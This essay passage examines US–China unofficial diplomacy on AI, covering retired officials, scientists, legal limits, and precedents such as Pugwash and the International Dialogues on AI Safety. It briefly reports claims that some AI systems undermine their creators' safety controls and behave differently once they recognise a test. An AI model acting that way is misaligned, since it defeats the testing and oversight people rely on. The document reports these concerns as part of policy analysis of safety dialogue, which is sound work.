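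Once the other side realises that one American professor's suggestion came from the White House, it may suspect that the next professor's did too. People who came to speak for themselves may then become as careful as officials. An organiser can limit the damage by keeping requests to carry messages rare and letting participants refuse them.

### How much can a listener learn from one remark?

Guarded people say little, but what they do say can be more informative. For example, suppose an American team wants to know whether Beijing is open to a proposal for sharing reports of serious AI accidents. Before the meeting, the team puts the chance at 20% (an invented figure).

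A serving Chinese adviser is at the table. If the government is open to the proposal, there is a 40% chance that the adviser will say something encouraging about it. If the government is not open, the chance is only 5%, because an adviser who contradicts policy in front of foreigners is taking a risk. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that the government is open once the adviser has spoken:

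(0.20 × 0.40) ÷ (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.08 ÷ 0.12, or about 67%.

A retired official at the same meeting speaks more freely and personally likes the proposal, so the chance of an encouraging remark is 70% if the government is open to the proposal and 50% if it is not. By the same calculation, the chance that the government is open after such a remark is 0.14 ÷ 0.54, or about 26%. The table shows the expected results over 100 such meetings.

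| | Serving adviser | Retired official |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging remarks in the 20 meetings where the government is open | 8 | 14 |
| Encouraging remarks in the 80 meetings where it is not | 4 | 40 |
| Chance that the government is open, after a remark | 67% | 26% |
| Chance that the government is open, after silence | 14% | 13% |

The adviser's remark is informative because the adviser is eight times as likely to make it when Beijing is open as when it is not. The retired official is only 1.4 times as likely to make it, so the remark mostly reflects that official's own views and is weak evidence about Beijing's.

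The team learns much less from the adviser's silence. It lowers the estimated chance that the government is open from 20% to about 14%, because the adviser usually keeps quiet anyway, speaking up in only 12 meetings out of 100. The adviser says nothing encouraging in 12 of the 20 meetings where the government is open. A team that took silence as a refusal would therefore abandon the proposal in 60% of the cases where Beijing might have considered it.

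A real team has to estimate these probabilities from how a person has behaved before, which is one reason to keep inviting the same people. The calculation also assumes that the remark goes beyond what is already in print. On 12 May 2026, the day before President Trump's visit to China began, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua published an article urging the two countries to work on narrow shared risks, including ways to communicate about AI incidents. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) summarises it alongside similar articles, and says that such views are not official policy but help to shape the debate. An adviser who repeated Xiao's published list in a closed meeting would tell the Americans little they could not have read.

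### Could the remark be a bluff?

A government might tell an adviser to sound encouraging when it has no intention of agreeing, either to delay new export controls or to find out how much the other side would concede. In the example, suppose that such instructions raise the chance of a misleading remark from 5% to 20%. The estimate after an encouraging remark then falls from 67% to 33%. If the chance reaches 29%, the adviser is no more informative than the retired official, and at 40% the remark provides no information.

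Official talks can easily test some bluffs. If Chinese participants had only pretended to be interested in renewed military talks, American negotiators would probably have found out once they raised the subject formally. That check was missing on AI for two years after Geneva. It had returned by September 2026, when government teams from the two countries discussed AI, according to China Daily.

Repeated meetings also discourage deception, since an adviser whose encouraging remarks come to nothing will find it harder to persuade the same people again. This protection is weaker if the adviser unknowingly passes on a false message, or if the government can send someone new. Founders Pledge suggests that participants ask how they can know a claim is true, which may lead to a way of checking it. It also points out that learning the other side is dishonest is useful in itself.

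An admission of weakness can serve the speaker's interest, though it is easy to believe because it seems to do the opposite. Jack Shanahan told NPR that he had begun to hear Chinese participants concede that their country was behind the United States in some areas of AI. The concession may well be honest, but it would also suit a government that wanted Washington to feel less threatened and relax its chip restrictions.

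### Is "personal capacity" a fiction?

Critics could say that nobody believes a serving general, or the chair of a national committee, who claims to speak only as an individual. This is largely true, and the worked example depends on it. If the Americans believed that the adviser's opinions had no connection with the government's, they would learn nothing about Beijing from an encouraging remark. The remark is valuable because they don't believe this, but their disbelief also makes the adviser reluctant to speak.

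The convention can still give governments deniability when both sides see through it, as long as both keep up the pretence. A ministry that publicly held a foreign adviser to a private remark would soon hear fewer such remarks.

A disclaimer that participants speak in a personal capacity protects governments more than it protects the speakers. Superiors can still punish an official for a remark that every foreign participant treated as personal, and a newspaper can call a professor an official. Confidentiality protects speakers better than a disclaimer does, but it can't protect them from colleagues who write the report on the meeting.

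The convention is least suitable when the listener urgently needs to know whether a message has authority behind it. In the reported case from 2020, American defence leaders heard of Chinese fears through unofficial dialogues but replied by telephoning their Chinese counterparts directly.

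## Do retired officials speak freely, and does anyone in office still listen?

As Ronald Reagan's secretary of state in the 1980s, George Shultz was wary of unofficial diplomacy. More than once he had his staff tell a foreign government that Washington was not involved in a Track II project, because he worried that the project's ideas would confuse people about American policy. He changed his mind after he left office and joined some of these talks. In *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, Shultz recalls a 2011 meeting on nuclear weapons that he sponsored at Stanford. Many of the Indians and Pakistanis there had held very senior posts "just a short time before", and they seemed eager to explore ideas that had been off limits to them in office.

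The meeting was part of the Ottawa Dialogue, a set of India–Pakistan projects at the University of Ottawa. For *Diplomacy Becomes Them*, Christiansen (2019), who had worked on the dialogue, interviewed its members. One said that people who had handled the relationship in senior posts knew what their governments were thinking and "where the leeway can be found". If a scholar suggests pulling troops back from a disputed line, for example, a retired defence secretary has probably been in the meeting where the army refused to do it, and may know which of its objections were serious.

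Retired officials also know whom to tell. A Pakistani member saw no point in briefing a prime minister, who is too busy, so went to the mid-ranking officials who do the detailed work. Seniority also helps retired officials get meetings. One Indian member described offering a briefing to the army chief, who was once a junior officer and still says, "OK, Sir, come and visit".

However, the person who receives the briefing is in the position Shultz was in during the 1980s. Another member of the dialogue remembered thinking, while in government, that an outsider could add nothing to embassy and intelligence reports. A former Indian foreign secretary could not recall anyone bringing him the results of unofficial talks when he was in office.

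### A debrief over a beer

In May 2024, around the time of the official AI talks in Geneva, American and Chinese experts met in Thailand to discuss military AI. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* draws on interviews with two American participants, Jack Shanahan and a former senior official who asked not to be named. Shanahan joined the dialogue series around 2020, just after retiring as the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center.

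The unnamed official said that good Track II dialogues have some connection to official ones, often through former officials who can go to their old colleagues and "basically debrief over a beer". In such a conversation, a serving official can ask whether the Chinese side seemed serious without putting the question in writing, but there is no record for anyone to check later. The team also used a more formal route. It met officials from the Pentagon's policy and emerging technology offices before the trip and had arranged to discuss the results with them afterwards. The American participants had to trust that their Chinese counterparts would also report back to their government. The unnamed official could only "hope the same thing happens" there.

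The American side wanted to finish a set of standards for testing military AI. In an earlier exercise, participants had imagined that a weapon from one fictional country, Green-Land or Blue-Land, killed a pilot from the other because of a fault in its algorithm. They quickly saw that nobody would believe a fault was to blame. The country that owned the weapon would need to show that it had tested it properly, and the other country would want to know that someone had found the fault before the weapon returned to service. According to the unnamed official, the exercise persuaded the Chinese participants that broad principles were not enough.

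People in these meetings sometimes spoke freely. During a discussion of acceptable error rates, one Chinese participant proposed a safety level of 75%. When the Americans objected to a 25% risk of an accident, he asked whether the loss was "one dead American". The official who told the story thought the participant might have been joking.

The series appears to have produced its standards. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), summarises a white paper that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed that December after nearly two years of discussion. One of its 22 recommended practices is that governments consider standards for investigating "high consequence incidents" and fixing their causes. The summary does not mention Thailand, but the white paper is very probably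 the one that the Thailand meeting was meant to finish, because the subject and dates match and CNAS also posted the DefenseScoop article on its own website (CNAS, 2024). The paper is evidence that the experts could agree, though either military may still test its weapons as before.

The unnamed official also claimed that without earlier Track II talks, AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Biden and Xi met in November 2023. The official said the subject was so complicated that officials needed to become comfortable with it before they would recommend it to their leaders. This claim is more modest than Shanahan's about the 2024 nuclear statement and easier to believe, but it also comes from someone who took part.

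### How quickly access fades

Access through former juniors cannot last, because juniors leave too. If an official retires with 20 useful contacts in government and a fifth of those remaining leave each year, about ten will still be there after three years and about two after ten years. In a career service like India's or Pakistan's, access may decline slowly at first, because the contacts who stay are also rising in rank.

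An American official can lose most of these contacts in a day. If 12 of the 20 are political appointees who leave when the presidency changes parties, eight remain at first and about four after three years. Even those four may not want their new superiors to know that they are meeting someone from the last administration.

Former Biden officials are now in roughly this position. Colin Kahl attended and spoke at the Brookings–Tsinghua round in Dubai in November 2025, ten months after President Trump returned to office, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue* (2025). He still had a place in the dialogue, but the political appointees he had worked with were out of government, and only career officials and officers remained. Other former Biden officials make their case in print. Chris McGuire has argued that the new official AI talks should aim for agreements that constrain China's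 AI development and, to a lesser extent, America's, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. An article can reach the new administration even if its author knows no one there, but writing one doesn't require having been an official.

China's ruling party does not lose elections, so the risk for its retired officials is falling out with the leadership. Fu Ying, years after serving as vice foreign minister, called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Three months later the two governments agreed to restart official talks, though no public evidence connects the two events. Fu's appearance suggests good standing, because a former official who had fallen out with the leadership would be unlikely to speak there.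 It is much weaker evidence that anyone in Beijing takes Fu's advice, since a government may be happy for a respected former diplomat to deliver a message abroad that it has already approved.

Personal standing can give retired officials access to foreign leaders decades after they leave office. In July 2023 Henry Kissinger, aged 100 and 46 years out of office, met President Xi in Beijing. Aaj English TV reported that he also saw the defence minister, Li Shangfu, who had declined direct talks with the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. A White House spokesman called it "unfortunate" that a private citizen could meet Li when the United States could not, according to Geo News' *After repeated US diplomatic duds, Henry Kissinger steals show in China* (2023).

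Xi received Kissinger in the guest-house complex where Kissinger had stayed on his first, secret visit to China in 1971. Kissinger had visited more than 100 times since then, according to Gan's *Xi hails 'old friend' Kissinger during meeting*. A source told the South China Morning Post that Kissinger was not travelling at Washington's request. Another source expected him to share his impressions with the American government when he got home, according to Radio Free Asia's *Kissinger meets China's President Xi*.

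Kissinger's reception is a poor guide to what other retired officials can expect. It shows access to the other side's government, which that government can grant for its own purposes. By welcoming Kissinger while refusing Austin, Beijing signalled to Washington how it wanted Americans to behave. The contact with Li was also short-lived, because China removed him as defence minister that October.

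Less famous retirees still get meetings in Beijing, though. In October 2025, former American officials held a security dialogue with Chinese counterparts in Guizhou and met senior Chinese officials, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (*NCUSCR Conducts U.S.-China Strategic Security Dialogue and Meetings with Senior Chinese Officials*). An American whose party is out of power may now find it easier to meet a Chinese minister than a U.S. cabinet secretary.

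### Closed circles in India and Pakistan

Unofficial talks in South Asia have relied on retired officials for longer than the AI dialogues have. The Neemrana Dialogue first met in 1991, after a crisis over Kashmir had alarmed Washington. Shah (1997), in *Non-Official Dialogue between India and Pakistan*, reports that the American officials who encouraged the process were counting on an "old boys net", in which former civil servants and officers would use their seniority to reach people in power, particularly in a crisis.

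The critics Shah cites doubted that the dialogue's members spoke candidly or still had access to people in office. They argued that people who had spent their careers defending a policy had a psychological stake in it, and they distrusted officials who became enthusiastic about peace only after retiring. When the hardest disputes came up, members tended to repeat their governments' positions. Khaled Ahmed, a former member, said members hid their own opinions by being "objective", which meant explaining what people at home would not accept.

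Shah argued that in both countries a former foreign secretary or army chief is an outsider to strategic policy, because a few people at the top make the decisions in secret. Their old connections helped with personal favours and little else. The same people also kept coming back to the talks, partly because being dropped would hurt a member's prestige.

Supporters told Shah that a stable group had built a rapport that newcomers would weaken. A former American diplomat said members had openly expressed views far from official opinion. Members regularly reported to both governments and sent them a joint paper on options for Kashmir. Shah could not establish that either government used the proposals, but thought both valued having a channel when official talks had stopped.

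The Ottawa Dialogue is more confident about its access. It has about 70 participants, many of whom "still have the ears of their successors", according to the University of Ottawa. Its director, Peter Jones, says the group tries to feed ideas into government quietly. Jones has an obvious interest in saying so, but Christiansen's interviews support part of the claim, since members could usually get a hearing. One member described current officials as "very polite and courteous" to their old seniors, but wondered how seriously those officials took the documents. Members also worried that former colleagues would think they had "gone soft".

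Serving officials may listen politely to retired ones and still change very little. A.S. Dulat, a former head of India's foreign intelligence agency, took part in an Ottawa dialogue for retired spies, who always recommended that the serving intelligence chiefs of India and Pakistan meet. Few people could have been better placed to give that advice, but after five rounds Dulat (2015) was still asking, in *Indo-Pak Track II Diplomacy*, why the chiefs could not meet. He complained that India's government neither recognised nor approved of Track II, and wrote that the group's success would depend on its continuing contacts with serving officials.

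Members of the Ottawa Dialogue also disagreed about how free they were. One told Christiansen that they were "freed of the inhibitions of office". Another said that they all attended with the consent of their governments, which were "amenable to what we are going to say". Shultz found the discussions he attended tough, "even brutal at times", but this doesn't prove that members spoke freely, because two retired generals can argue harshly while both defend their governments' official positions.

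A similar circle may be forming in the AI dialogues. According to a commentary in China-US Focus, most participants in recent Track II talks on AI have been foreign policy and military professionals.

### What the law still forbids

Retired officials can be blunt in public. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, defended the new official AI talks at an event in July 2026. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes her as saying that dialogue helps the United States understand China's vulnerabilities and "how to exploit" them. A serving diplomat could hardly say that just before the talks. Chinese participants can also read her remark, which gives them a reason to be more careful.

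Officials must still protect secrets after they retire. A retired American official may tell a Chinese professor that a proposal would fail in Washington, but may not cite the classified assessment behind that judgement. China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, also restricts people's jobs and foreign travel for a period after they leave posts with access to secrets, and their duty of secrecy continues after that period ends. The Chinese retirees with the most recent knowledge may therefore be the hardest to bring to a meeting abroad.

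American law bars former senior officials, for one year after leaving, from representing a foreign government or political party before American officials, or advising one, in order to influence an official decision. The current regulation is on FindLaw, and the Justice Department's *Public Relations Activities Undertaken for a Foreign Corporation* quotes the underlying statute. A separate one-year rule, available on govinfo, bars people who worked on trade or treaty negotiations from using protected information from an ongoing negotiation to represent or advise anyone else about it.

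Neither rule appears to stop a former official from telling old colleagues what Chinese experts said, but a difficulty arises if the Chinese government asks the official to press for a change in American policy. Passing on views and pressing for a change can sound alike, so a careful participant would say where an idea came from and whether they were recommending it or reporting it.

The best-known restriction is the Logan Act of 1799. It forbids American citizens to deal with a foreign government without US authorization if they intend to influence that government in a dispute with the United States or to defeat American policy. The maximum penalty is three years in prison. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Logan Act* (2018), prosecutors had apparently brought only two cases, in 1803 and 1853, and won neither. Courts might also find the law too vague or an unconstitutional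 limit on speech.

Hemel and Posner (2017), in *The Logan Act and its Limits*, argue for a narrow reading of the Act, under which contacts are probably lawful if the government knows their nature and purpose and lets them go ahead. If so, the Thailand team's meetings at the Pentagon gave it some legal protection as well as a way to get its ideas to officials. The Act also covers only dealings with foreign governments and their officers or agents, which clearly includes a Chinese colonel on active duty but less clearly a professor at a state university.

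Former officials who might return to power run a greater legal risk than scholars, because they have something to offer foreign governments. Hemel and Posner imagine Barack Obama, after leaving office, urging European leaders to retaliate against the United States and promising that the Democrats would later reward them, which they consider a clear violation of the Logan Act. A former Biden official who told Chinese officials to reject a Trump proposal and wait for better terms from a Democratic president would come uncomfortably close to that. Prosecution would still be unlikely. Political opponents would be much more likely to accuse the former official of breaking the law, and that prospect could be enough to make someone avoid the subject.

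### The case of Asad Durrani

Pakistan punished a retired official for speaking too openly with a former adversary, though in a book rather than in unofficial talks. Asad Durrani headed Inter-Services Intelligence, the country's most powerful spy agency, from 1990 to 1992. In 2018 he published *The Spy Chronicles* with Dulat and the Indian journalist Aditya Sinha. The army summoned him to explain himself under a code of conduct that it said covered "all serving and retired military personnel", according to Arab News. In February 2019 it announced that he had broken the code and would lose his pension and other benefits (Associated Press, 2019). The authorities also banned him from travelling abroad. He challenged the penalty in court that April (Sheerazi, 2019, *Durrani challenges military court's decision in IHC*).

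The book grew out of Track II meetings. Dulat credits Durrani with suggesting the dialogue for retired spies, and the two wrote a paper together in 2011. Their first conversation for the book took place in Istanbul in May 2016, after one of these meetings, according to Outlook India's *Espionage Diary*. The Daily Times reports that Peter Jones facilitated the private sessions in Istanbul and Bangkok that produced the book.

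Durrani had been meeting Indian counterparts for years, apparently without punishment, before the book appeared, which suggests that publishing it was the main offence. The content was also sensitive, implying for instance that Pakistan had cooperated in the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden. A Hudson Institute commentary argues instead that any secrets from Durrani's time in office were 25 years old, and that the sight of two spy chiefs being friends upset the authorities.

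The defence ministry's later arguments partly support that view. The ministry opposed lifting the travel ban, telling the Islamabad High Court that Durrani had been in contact with "hostile elements" since 2008 and that his plans to attend conferences abroad could endanger national security, according to Newsweek Pakistan. The court found "no basis" for the ban and ordered the government to lift it, the magazine reported. But other retired officers had already seen the ministry use Durrani's years of contact with Indians against him.

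### The Sanya Initiative

Durrani's accusers thought he was too close to India. American critics have made a similar complaint about retired officers who meet Chinese generals. The Sanya Initiative began in February 2008 on the Chinese island of Hainan. Bill Owens, a retired admiral and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, led the American side, and the China Association for International Friendly Contact hosted.

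Members of the Sanya Initiative had no trouble getting meetings. In 2009 Owens took the Chinese delegation to see Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, according to The Taiwan Link's *Access and Influence* (2009), a critical blog post. The Stimson Center's *U.S.-China Sanya Initiative 7th Meeting Report* records that the two delegations met Senators John McCain and Tom Cotton in 2016. At a later meeting in China they saw General Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the commission that runs the Chinese military, according to the Stimson Center. Critics worried that this access was too effective at carrying Beijing's message.

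The fullest version of the charge appeared in a draft of the 2011 report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission left the passage out of the final report, but the Washington Free Beacon obtained it and reported on it in *Chinese Communists Influence U.S. Policy Through Ex-Military Officials*. The draft called the Chinese host a front for a political department of the military and argued that Beijing used the exchanges to spread its preferred views. It also said that Chinese officers had asked the Americans to press for a delay in the Pentagon's annual report on China's military. Ronald Fogleman, a former Air Force chief of staff, reportedly raised the delay with American officials, without success.

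Owens had answered such criticism in writing, saying that he started the initiative to serve American interests, that senior officials knew of and supported it, and that he consulted closely with the American embassy. He confirmed that the Chinese side had brought up the Pentagon report but said he had never lobbied to change it. His answer does not rule out the draft's account of Fogleman, whom the Free Beacon could not reach. Owens also had business interests in China and declined to discuss his finances.

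Much of the draft's case rests on similarities between what the American members wrote and what Beijing wanted. Owens wrote, for example, that the United States should review the law under which it sells arms to Taiwan, as Beijing would like. But he may have held that view before he met the Chinese generals, or they may have welcomed him because he held it. Comparing what the American members wrote before and after 2008 would help show whether contact with the generals changed their views. The request about the Pentagon report is stronger evidence of an attempt to use the group, because it was for a specific favour. It is also evidence that officials can receive a retired general politely and still refuse a request.

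Critics could also point to the funding, because the China-United States Exchange Foundation, based in Hong Kong, helped pay for the tenth meeting in 2018, according to the EastWest Institute's *U.S.-China Sanya Initiative Dialogue* (2021). The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, took over the series in 2020 and renamed it. Stimson's *The US-China Military-to-Military Dialogue* (2024) reports new leadership, funders and participants, including four "recently retired" American generals who went to Beijing in November 2023. The Chinese host is the same. Recently retired generals should have better contacts in the Pentagon than their predecessors did, but any retired for less than a year are still subject to the ban on representing a foreign government.

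## What can experts without government ties contribute?

A computer scientist who has never worked for a government has no past policy to defend, but also has no former junior colleagues in government to contact. Such experts mainly contribute technical knowledge to unofficial talks, which governments are short of. Founders Pledge notes that governments struggle to keep scientific staff and often lack a basic understanding of the technologies they regulate.

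An independent expert can also criticise both governments at less risk than an official, and listeners are unlikely to mistake the criticism for an offer. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers, recommends that participants work on technical questions together instead of negotiating. This is easier for scientists than for officials, because if an official admits that the other side's safety test is better, colleagues at home may ask what their government got in return.

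Outsiders have gaps in their knowledge too. Founders Pledge points out that secrecy prevents most of them from fully understanding nuclear war planning. Similarly, a researcher may know how an AI model fails without knowing how an army plans to use it.

### Testing models for dangerous abilities

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents collected in April 2024. Both countries wanted developers to test AI systems, but for different things. Under American policy, developers were to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The closest Chinese equivalent came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. CAICT treated hazardous chemicals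 as a kind of harmful content that a model should not produce.

Two officials could agree to "test for dangerous capabilities" while each has a different test in mind, and a researcher who has run both kinds of test would probably notice. Suppose a model refuses 990 out of 1,000 questions about dangerous chemicals, which gives it 99% on a content test. To measure what researchers call "uplift", testers would compare novices who have only the internet with novices who also have the model. If 10% of the first group and 30% of the second produce a workable plan, the model has tripled the success rate despite its 99% on the content test.

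The comparison is dated. Much of its American evidence comes from an executive order that President Trump has since rescinded, and Siddiqui and colleagues already saw the two countries' tests becoming more alike.

Scientists also have to be careful about which parts of testing they share. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn that tests for chemical, biological or nuclear abilities involve secret information that could leak. They see less risk in research on shared protocols and on verification, meaning ways to check a rival's claims about its AI systems. As a precedent, they cite the early 1960s, when the United States described to the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive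 about the weapons.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggested a similar approach at a Brookings event in October 2026. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he said technical exchanges could improve safety without binding either country. He proposed topics including how to test for loss of control and what to do about AI systems that behave differently once they recognise a test.

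### Pugwash and the sealed seismometers

The best-known precedent for talks between scientists is the Pugwash Conferences, named after the Canadian village where 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in 1957. The physicist Leo Szilard went to the first one worried that the Soviet scientists would repeat their government's public positions. Szilard explained in *Leo Szilard* that the Americans would then have had "almost no choice" but to repeat Washington's positions. He learned more from informal conversations, in which a listener might reply with only a frown or a smile.

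By 1962, official talks on banning nuclear tests had stalled over inspections. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, so each side needed a way to tell the two apart. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* records an estimate that a good network of stations could identify at least 90% of five-kiloton disturbances and locate them to within about five miles. One-kiloton explosions were much harder to identify. Even if the countries ignored anything below five kilotons, ambiguous tremors might lead to 100 inspection demands a year.

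The Soviet government did not want foreign inspectors travelling around the country. According to Bevard (1962), Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, told an audience that November that the Soviet Union saw secrecy as a way to make up for having fewer missiles than the United States. An inspector on the way to a suspicious tremor might see where the missiles were.

At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists worked out a proposal for "black boxes", sealed containers of instruments that would record seismic activity without a foreign crew (British Pugwash, 2025). The seal would make it difficult for the host country to alter the readings. Better readings from inside the country would make it possible to identify more tremors as earthquakes, leaving fewer for inspectors to visit. The physicists could suggest putting foreign-monitored instruments on Soviet soil as a technical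 matter, whereas a Soviet diplomat who suggested it would have been making a concession.

In January 1963 the Soviet Union offered to accept three inspections a year. The United States, which had demanded 10 to 12, lowered its demand to seven, and a settlement seemed possible before the talks stalled again, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. The treaty the governments signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It still allowed underground tests, so it didn't need black boxes or inspectors.

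Founders Pledge reports that Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, and Glenn Seaborg, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, credited Pugwash with a breakthrough. But the black boxes cannot fully explain the Soviet offer of three inspections, because Moscow had proposed the same number between 1959 and 1961. The treaty also left out underground tests, which the boxes were meant to detect. The scientists probably helped by giving negotiators something to discuss besides the number of inspectors.

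Scientists returned to the idea in the 1980s. Thomas Cochran, who worked for an American environmental organisation, collaborated with the Soviet Academy of Sciences on a private seismic verification project, which he describes in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*. This time they installed the instruments, placing American seismometers near the main Soviet test site in 1986.

### American knowledge and Soviet access

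According to Founders Pledge's summary, Matthew Evangelista observed that at times the American scientists in these meetings understood the risks in detail but were far from policymaking, while their Soviet colleagues knew less but had better access to their leaders. The Soviet military kept even basic figures on the balance of forces so secret that moderates in Moscow depended on foreign contacts for them.

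An American whom nobody in Washington listened to could therefore still influence Soviet policy through a Soviet scientist in the same talks who had access to officials. Organisers who judge each participant separately can miss such pairings. In an AI dialogue, an American who designs uplift tests might contribute most by explaining them to a Chinese scholar who advises a ministry.

The scientists' independence did not protect them from suspicion at home. One Reagan administration official called Pugwash "an unwitting tool of the Kremlin, if not worse". Its first patron, the industrialist Cyrus Eaton, had added to the suspicion by praising the Soviet Union in public. In September 1960 newspapers quoted Eaton blaming the State Department for the choice of Moscow as the site of the next conference. According to the historian Sachse, the three American scientists on the Pugwash committee reacted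 most strongly. They had good reason to object, since readers could easily mistake Eaton's views for theirs.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The closest modern equivalent is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), whose members come mostly from China, North America and Europe. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of computing's Turing Award, convened the first session with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. They met near Oxford in October 2023, just before Britain's AI Safety Summit. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series, takes no money from corporate AI labs. Fynn Heide, who co-founded the forum, helped write the 2023 guide for organisers, and Saad Siddiqui works at the forum, so both have an interest in such talks going well.

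The table sorts the 32 people who signed the statement from the July 2025 Shanghai session, using the affiliations IDAIS published. It includes Xue Lan as a serving adviser and Fu Ying as a retired official, although IDAIS lists neither tie.

| Tie to government | Chinese institutions | Institutions elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Serving adviser | 1 | 0 |
| Retired official | 1 | 0 |
| State-backed research institute | 4 | 0 |
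| University | 6 | 8 |
| Company or non-profit | 3 | 6 |
| No affiliation given | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 17 |

Most signatories appear to be independent of government, but some work for AI companies. Sam Bowman works for Anthropic, and Zhu Yibo co-founded the Chinese developer StepFun. Neither answers to a ministry, but their employers have an obvious interest in rules about testing. Two other signatories work for CAICT, the institute behind the Chinese benchmark, so the discussion included people close to the design of China's tests. A serving official, Ong Chen Hui of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, was also a signatory at the 2024 session in Venice.

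In Shanghai the scientists said that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety controls, and they asked governments to require safety tests before and after release. Their latest statement, from London in April 2026, concerns cyberattacks and biological weapons. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) prints it in both languages. The scientists expected groups with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They urged the leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test models for cyber and biological dangers, "so consequential judgements are not left to developers alone".

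The London statement makes one point that is unwelcome to the United States and another that is unwelcome to China. It calls for a legal agreement on when developers must delay a release, whereas American companies' testing promises to the White House were voluntary. It also says that delays matter most for models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall them, and several leading Chinese developers publish their weights. Official delegations would have struggled to agree on either point.

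After the sessions in Beijing in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025, these scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives. The organisers say that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", but hosts can easily do that, and the organisers' account names none of them. The organisers describe no comparable meeting in Washington, though policymakers joined the scientists for a day in Venice. During the Shanghai session, the city's party secretary, Chen Jining, also met Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the signatories. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) presents that meeting as part of the World AI Conference, so it is not evidence of what the dialogue achieved. The meeting does suggest that fame can give a scientist who has never held office access to senior officials.

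### Does "independent" mean the same in both countries?

Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to be closer to their government on average, because the Chinese state has more influence over universities and companies and plays a larger part in developing advanced AI. Their main example is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which they call a quasi-government organisation with central and municipal funding. It was also a leading developer of AI models when they wrote in 2023, and they thought it arguably had no American equivalent. Three of its leaders signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing.

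These links may limit what Chinese scientists can say and change how foreigners hear them. If a professor criticises China's safety rules, an American listener may suspect that the party approved the remark, even if the professor is speaking independently, and may assume that any defence of the rules was required. Guest and colleagues recommend explaining the limits of each participant's influence, so that others don't feel deceived if that person's institution later does the opposite of what they said.

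American experts have their own reasons for caution. Researchers whose laboratory depends on Pentagon grants may not want to criticise Pentagon policy. Those with security clearances may worry that foreign friendships will put their clearances at risk. Someone who hopes for a job in the next administration may want to sound tough on China. Many American participants come from think tanks, and Founders Pledge compares partisan think tanks to a "government-in-waiting". Guest and colleagues also warn that meeting Chinese counterparts could damage a career.

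Government rules apply to university scientists too. Bucknall and colleagues note that academics who work with researchers in a rival country may have to check whether those researchers are on sanctions lists and consult export-control rules.

American and Chinese experts still face unequal political pressure. An American who offends Washington can usually look for work at a private university, a company or a foundation, while a Chinese professor who offends the party has fewer such options. An organiser can learn more by asking what a participant stands to lose, and who could take it away, than by asking whether the person works for a government.

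### Should anyone pay for talks that no government hears?

Founders Pledge does not recommend funding unofficial dialogues that are completely disconnected from policymaking. It says a scientific conference may be more suitable if the only purpose is to solve a technical problem. Kyle Chan of Brookings made a related point at the October event, saying that it matters "to have the buy-in from Beijing" through official talks. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two governments proposed a system in September 2026 for notifying each other of dangerous AI incidents. If scientists had a good idea for such a system, it would be wasted unless someone told the officials.

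The objection does not rule out dialogues like IDAIS. Founders Pledge itself recommended funding FAR.AI, which housed the series. This arrangement lasted until the Safe AI Forum became a separate non-profit in 2025 (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, 2025).

Scientists can also influence people outside government, including those at the companies that build AI models. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing in March 2024. Two months later, Zhipu joined other AI companies in making safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, which Siddiqui and colleagues cite as a sign of continued Chinese engagement. Zhipu may have intended to join anyway, but it didn't have to wait for a treaty to do so. Founders Pledge suggests that experts can also encourage research without officials' involvement, because if one side keeps bringing serious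 research to meetings, the other may start its own to avoid embarrassment.

Public appeals are easier to organise, but their effects are harder to assess. In October 2025, Hinton, Bengio and Russell were among more than 700 people who called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support, according to RTHK's *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025). Other signatories included Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The appeal gained authority from the scientists and attention from the celebrities, but it would need more than attention to change the law.

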